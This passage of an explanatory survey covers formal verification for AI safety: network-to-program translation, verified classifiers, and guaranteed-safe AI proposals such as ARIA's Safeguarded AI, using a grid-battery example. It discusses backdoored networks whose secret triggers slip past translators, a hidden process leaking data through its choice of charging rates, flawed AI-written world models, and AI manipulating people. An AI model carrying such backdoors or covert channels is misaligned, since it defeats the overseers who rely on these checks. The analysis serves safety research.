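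Sparsity reduces capability much more than bilinear layers do. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models do better on both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They have also trained sparse models to imitate the internal workings of ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

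### Turning a network into a program

Translating a network into ordinary code would let people check it with the tools used for checking programs. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents MIPS, a fully automatic method for translating simple algorithms learned by small recurrent networks into code. Recurrent networks read their input one item at a time and update an internal state.

Suppose such a network reads bits and reports whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. Its internal state consists of decimal numbers, but they cluster around two values, one for "odd" and one for "even". MIPS replaces each cluster with a whole number, records how each new bit changes the state, and searches for a short formula that fits. Here the formula is "switch if the bit is 1, otherwise stay the same". MIPS writes this as a few lines of Python, and a short proof by induction shows that the program is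 correct for inputs of any length.

This works only if the network's state reduces to a manageable set of whole numbers. *Weights to Code* (2026) avoids this restriction by starting with a transformer designed to be easier to translate, and its method can also handle continuous quantities. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes work that recovered readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks.

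For large language models, translation is only partial and approximate. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses a language model to write short programs that imitate individual attention heads. Some of these programs can replace the heads without substantially changing the model's behaviour, but the rest of the network remains untranslated.

If a translator learns from sample runs of a network with the same backdoor as `even`, the samples will practically never include K. The translator will then produce a program that checks the last bit. A verifier will correctly prove that this program is right on all 2⁶⁴ inputs, even though the network is still wrong on K.

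Replacing the network with the program removes the backdoor, even though nobody found it, but also removes any rare behaviour that was useful, such as the correct handling of an unusual emergency. If people keep running the network because it is faster or more capable, the proof gives them false confidence.

A proof that the program and the network agree would solve this problem. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses an automatic solver to check whether a small circuit taken from a transformer makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a stated set. If the trigger is in that set and affects the circuit, the check fails. But the proof covers only the extracted circuit, and the researchers don't aim to verify whole language models.

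### Checked parts of unchecked systems

Of the restricted designs, bilinear networks seem the most likely to approach frontier performance, because they give up the least. Nobody appears to have trained one at close to frontier scale. By 2025 the largest open language models had about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition. The tools proved only local statements about that network.

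A small verified network can be useful as part of a larger system. One set of competition problems used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that could screen messages to a chatbot, for example by recognising when a user asks whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and found the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

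α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, but the statement was true in only 418 of them. In the other 662, it found a point in the box that the classifier gets wrong, although such a point may not correspond to any real sentence. Even the 418 proofs cover only the small classifier. They don't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, where an attacker could plant a backdoor that moves a chosen sentence out of its box.

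## Proposals for AI systems with proved safety guarantees

Verifying one small network inside a larger system leaves most of the system unproved. Some researchers want to prove instead that a whole AI system, however powerful, won't cause certain kinds of harm. Such a proof has to cover the system's effects on the outside world, so it needs a mathematical description of that world as well as of the program. The largest effort so far, a £59 million British programme called Safeguarded AI, began in 2024 and aimed to provide these proofs for AI controllers in settings such as power grids. By 2026 it had turned mainly to proving that software is secure, which requires much less knowledge of the physical world.

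### Machines that run only proved programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extends proof-carrying code from packet filters to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. AI systems would write both the code and the proof. People would choose the specification and keep control of the proof checker, which can be very short. One checker for general mathematics has 300 lines of Python. Even an AI far more intelligent than its users cannot prove a false statement.

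One proposal is to build the checks into hardware. A chip would run only programs that come with a proof that they comply with the chip's rules. A drone or a DNA synthesis machine would check for a proof before each restricted action, an arrangement called a provable contract. Suppose terrorists want to use an AI to design a deadly virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. The chips, the laboratory's machines and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to get past all of them.

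Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs in use to be mostly ordinary code, because neural networks look too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and other tools would translate what it had learned into such code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes doing this with a network that had learned to add, then using Dafny to prove that the resulting Python code adds any numbers correctly.

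"Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI" starts its argument from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it holds in every situation the axioms allow. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of safety exists, some sequence of events must break the safety rule, and a powerful enough AI may find it.

This is correct for a finite machine that someone has described exactly. But the only proof might be a list of all 2ᵐ states, which nobody could write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe. The theorem also doesn't help when a machine departs from its description, as memory chips do under a row-hammer attack.

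### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader family of approaches. A "guaranteed safe" system comes with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that it never breaks a rule or that it does so with at most a stated probability. Three parts produce the guarantee. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how reliably the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

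The image classifiers in the previous section needed no world model because the proofs concerned only their inputs and outputs. Whether an action injures somebody depends on what happens afterwards, so a proof that it won't requires a world model. That model also has to represent uncertainty. It can give probabilities where people know the odds. Otherwise it lists what might happen, and the guarantee has to hold in every listed case.

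Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels, specifications on eight and verifiers on eleven. Here are some examples:

| Part | Less rigorous version | More rigorous version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A model of causes and effects that experts have fully audited |
| Specification | Rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | Rules that people have written in a formal language |
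| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proof that the probability of failure is below a stated limit |

A perfect proof about a poor simulator guarantees very little, so the parts have to be good together.

### One decision about a battery

Power grids are a natural place to start. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that grid operators already work under explicit rules. Supply must equal demand, lines and voltages must stay within limits, and the system must remain stable if a plausible failure occurs.

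Suppose a town gets all its power through one line. The town has a large battery, and an AI decides when to charge it. The world model has three statements:

- Over any five minutes, the town's demand changes by at most 3 megawatts (MW).
- Demand never exceeds 95 MW.
- The line carries the town's demand plus whatever the battery draws.

The specification is that the line never carries more than 100 MW.

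Demand is now 80 MW and power is cheap, so the AI proposes charging at 15 MW for ten minutes. The verifier calculates that demand could reach 83 MW in the first five minutes, for a total of 98 MW, and 86 MW in the next five, for a total of 101 MW. It rejects the plan and returns the second case as a counterexample. The AI then proposes charging at 15 MW for the first five minutes and 14 MW for the next five. The worst-case totals are now 98 MW and 100 MW, so the plan passes.

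If the AI can't find a plan that passes, a simple backup controller leaves the battery idle. The line then carries at most 95 MW, so a safe choice always exists.

A real grid has many lines and much more complicated physics. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes a controller with a similar loop. A trained model proposes an action, and a safety module simulates the next step and corrects the action if necessary. Simulating one step gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof that covers every future the grid model allows.

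Another option is to prove the controller safe once, so that nobody has to check each plan. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) covers the case where a vendor supplies a finished, opaque controller. The method searches for a set of states that the system can never leave after entering. If the set contains no forbidden state, the system stays safe forever once inside it.

Suppose someone can show that the battery's controller, which decides every five minutes, never draws more than 97 MW minus the current demand. Demand can rise by at most 3 MW before the next decision, so the total load never exceeds 100 MW.

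### What an opaque AI can still do

In the battery example, nobody has to understand how the AI works. It can be much easier to describe how the world works than to understand how a capable AI does. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, where the rules are far simpler than a program that plays well.

The verifier may also stop a backdoor in the AI from causing harm. Suppose someone has trained the AI to charge at 60 MW when a meter shows a secret value K. The verifier rejects that plan as it would any other unsafe plan, without anyone needing to find K. Like checking an agent's plans before they run, this method blocks the harmful action but doesn't identify the hidden process behind it.

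However, the specification covers only the line. A hidden process could choose safe plans that wear out the battery, or charge it when prices are highest to benefit a particular power company. It could also leak data, as Lampson's service did through its bills. If 128 charging rates would pass the check, each choice can carry 7 bits. At one choice every five minutes, anyone who can measure the line could receive about 2,000 bits a day.

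The owner could remove this freedom by accepting only the single best plan, but the verifier would then have to prove that no other plan is better.

An error in the world model can do more damage. Power lines can safely carry less current on hot days. If an AI writes the model and leaves this out, the verifier will approve plans that overload the line in a heatwave, even though every proof is valid. Hot weather then triggers the harm, and the flaw that allows it is in the world model rather than in the controller.

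This is a realistic worry, because Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to write many world models. People can write a world model for an aircraft controller, but probably not for the world economy. One suggestion is for language models to write world models as readable programs that experts would audit. This helps if the program is short, but auditors of a very long one face the same problem as people looking for a backdoor in any large program.

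### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funder of ambitious research, runs the Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, sets out a plan for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within agreed limits. Some AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, others would search for proofs, and a training process would produce a controller that is easy to verify. One sample specification limits the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unhurt if it had done nothing.

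Dalrymple ultimately hoped that governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. Dalrymple thought they might agree if the work took under 15 years and the restricted systems captured more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way.

In April 2025, nine teams had funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA had also set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning.

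ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

ARIA then dropped the next funding round for physical applications such as grids. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because the plan had assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper around one system does little to stop an attacker who can get a similar model without one.

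Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Ammann's new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. She also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Controllers for physical systems remain a long-term goal, but cybersecurity comes first.

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight security projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. Under ARIA's current call for proposals, teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system. The programme ends in late 2027.

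The change is sensible given how quickly AI has improved. But ARIA cancelled the funding round that would have tested the original idea, so nobody knows whether a gatekeeper can run part of a grid well enough for an operator to want one.

### What teams have built

The best demonstration on real vehicles predates all three proposals. In its HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA tested formally verified software, including the operating-system core seL4, on machines including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. This is strong evidence that proofs can make software more secure, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove a helicopter will fly safely, because that would need a model of the air and the pilot.

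ARIA's application projects have mostly produced preparatory work. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. An Oxford group works on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two results from 2026: a method for coordinating large numbers of these devices and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid. It lists no proved guarantee for either. ARIA is also funding Galois, a software company, to develop a benchmark that measures how well AI can reason formally about code.

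No team appears to have published measured results for a complete gatekeeper, with all three parts, in a working physical system.

### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the physical world is too messy for strong proofs. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Even if they did, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

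Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what all human DNA does. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier critic, Ben Goertzel, who warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

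Goertzel's worry is the easiest to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that current theories are extremely accurate under many conditions, and a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. For example, new discoveries about quantum gravity are unlikely to change predictions of how a battery behaves.

The best reply to Dickson, and one that works for the battery, is to choose narrower problems. In the discussion under Dickson's post, Omohundro compares the situation to the halting problem. Nobody can verify all software, but engineers can design particular programs to be verifiable. Dalrymple likewise looked for applications that scientists already understand and can measure and predict.

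To refuse every DNA sequence on a list of known pathogens, a machine needs only a reliable way to compare sequences with the list. Tegmark and Omohundro's virus example requires the machine to make only sequences that are "provably safe for humans", which takes biological knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says doesn't exist. Narrowing the problem to the list avoids this objection but gives up the claim that everything the machine makes is safe.

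Supporters also propose conservative models, which allow for a wider range of events than will really happen. If nobody is sure that demand changes by at most 3 MW in five minutes, the model can allow for changes of up to 10 MW. The proof still works, but at a demand of 80 MW the battery can charge at only 10 MW instead of 17.

*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) describes filters that correct unsafe commands from any controller, even one whose workings the vendor keeps secret. It notes that researchers don't yet know how much such filters would limit a device's ability to support the grid. One critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to think that conservative models can be both correct and useful. That seems too strong for a battery, but the critic may well be right about harder cases.

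Dalrymple and colleagues reply more ambitiously that an AI able to carry out elaborate, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument isn't convincing, because a dangerous plan needs only one route that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every route.

They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making the assumptions explicit is useful, but it doesn't make them accurate enough to support a guarantee.

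### Specifying harm to people

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that some specifications are very hard to write. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure may track harm well in ordinary cases but fail when a capable AI searches for plans that satisfy it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

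One reply is to specify what the whole system does instead of what each part does. Nobody can formally define what it means for a self-driving car's camera to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but a collision is much easier to define, and it is what people want to prevent. The car's world model can allow for any pedestrian movement up to a certain speed instead of predicting what the pedestrian will do, and the proof then has to cover every such movement.

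This works for physical safety, but not for an AI that might manipulate people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents the approach as a way to handle AI systems that are no longer safe to interact with directly, because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter under that post asks how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology. If the model assumes that a reader might do anything after reading a message, the verifier must reject every message, since any of them might lead to harm. Using a less cautious model requires knowing what the AI can't persuade people to do.

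The replies about narrower domains or probabilities don't solve this problem. The remaining option is to keep such an AI away from people and let it produce only things like charging schedules, which a checker can judge without a theory of psychology. The commenter wanted to know what share of economically valuable work such an AI could still do.

### Guarantees about a model

Dickson also objects that supporters expect proofs to guarantee that complex systems in the physical world never fail. Martinez Suñe, who now leads science and technology for the ARIA programme, replies that this misdescribes the framework, because the specification can limit the probability of harm without requiring it to be zero.

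This correction is fair, at least for Dalrymple and colleagues, though Tegmark and Omohundro do write that violating a provable contract would be "provably physically impossible". But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the verifier calculates the probability from the world model, and a wrong model gives a wrong probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance of such an error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan with a valid proof stays safe for n steps with probability at least

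(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For the battery, suppose demand has a one-in-a-million chance of changing by more than the model allows in any five-minute period. A year has 105,120 such periods, so the proof guarantees safety for a full year with a probability of about 90%. Someone also has to justify the one-in-a-million figure. Observing no exceptions for about 28 years would support it with 95% confidence, but only if the periods were independent and future demand behaved like past demand. The proof then depends on the same extrapolation that makes testing unreliable.

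A monitor helps with this by comparing incoming measurements with the world model and switching to the backup controller when they disagree. The critic who called conservative models risible thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

That criticism fails because the guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks the condition. If demand jumps by 5 MW in five minutes, the monitor can idle the battery, and the line is then safe as long as demand stays below 95 MW. This is a weaker assumption than the AI's plan relied on. However, the line may be overloaded briefly before the switch, and in some systems a brief failure can do serious harm.

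Proofs about software avoid much of this trouble, because people design computers to behave as described. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but argues that it can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. ARIA's new plan largely fits that view, since its main aim is to make society harder to attack. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control depend on. It could keep an intruder out of a grid's control system, but it wouldn't stop the grid's own AI controller from overloading a line.
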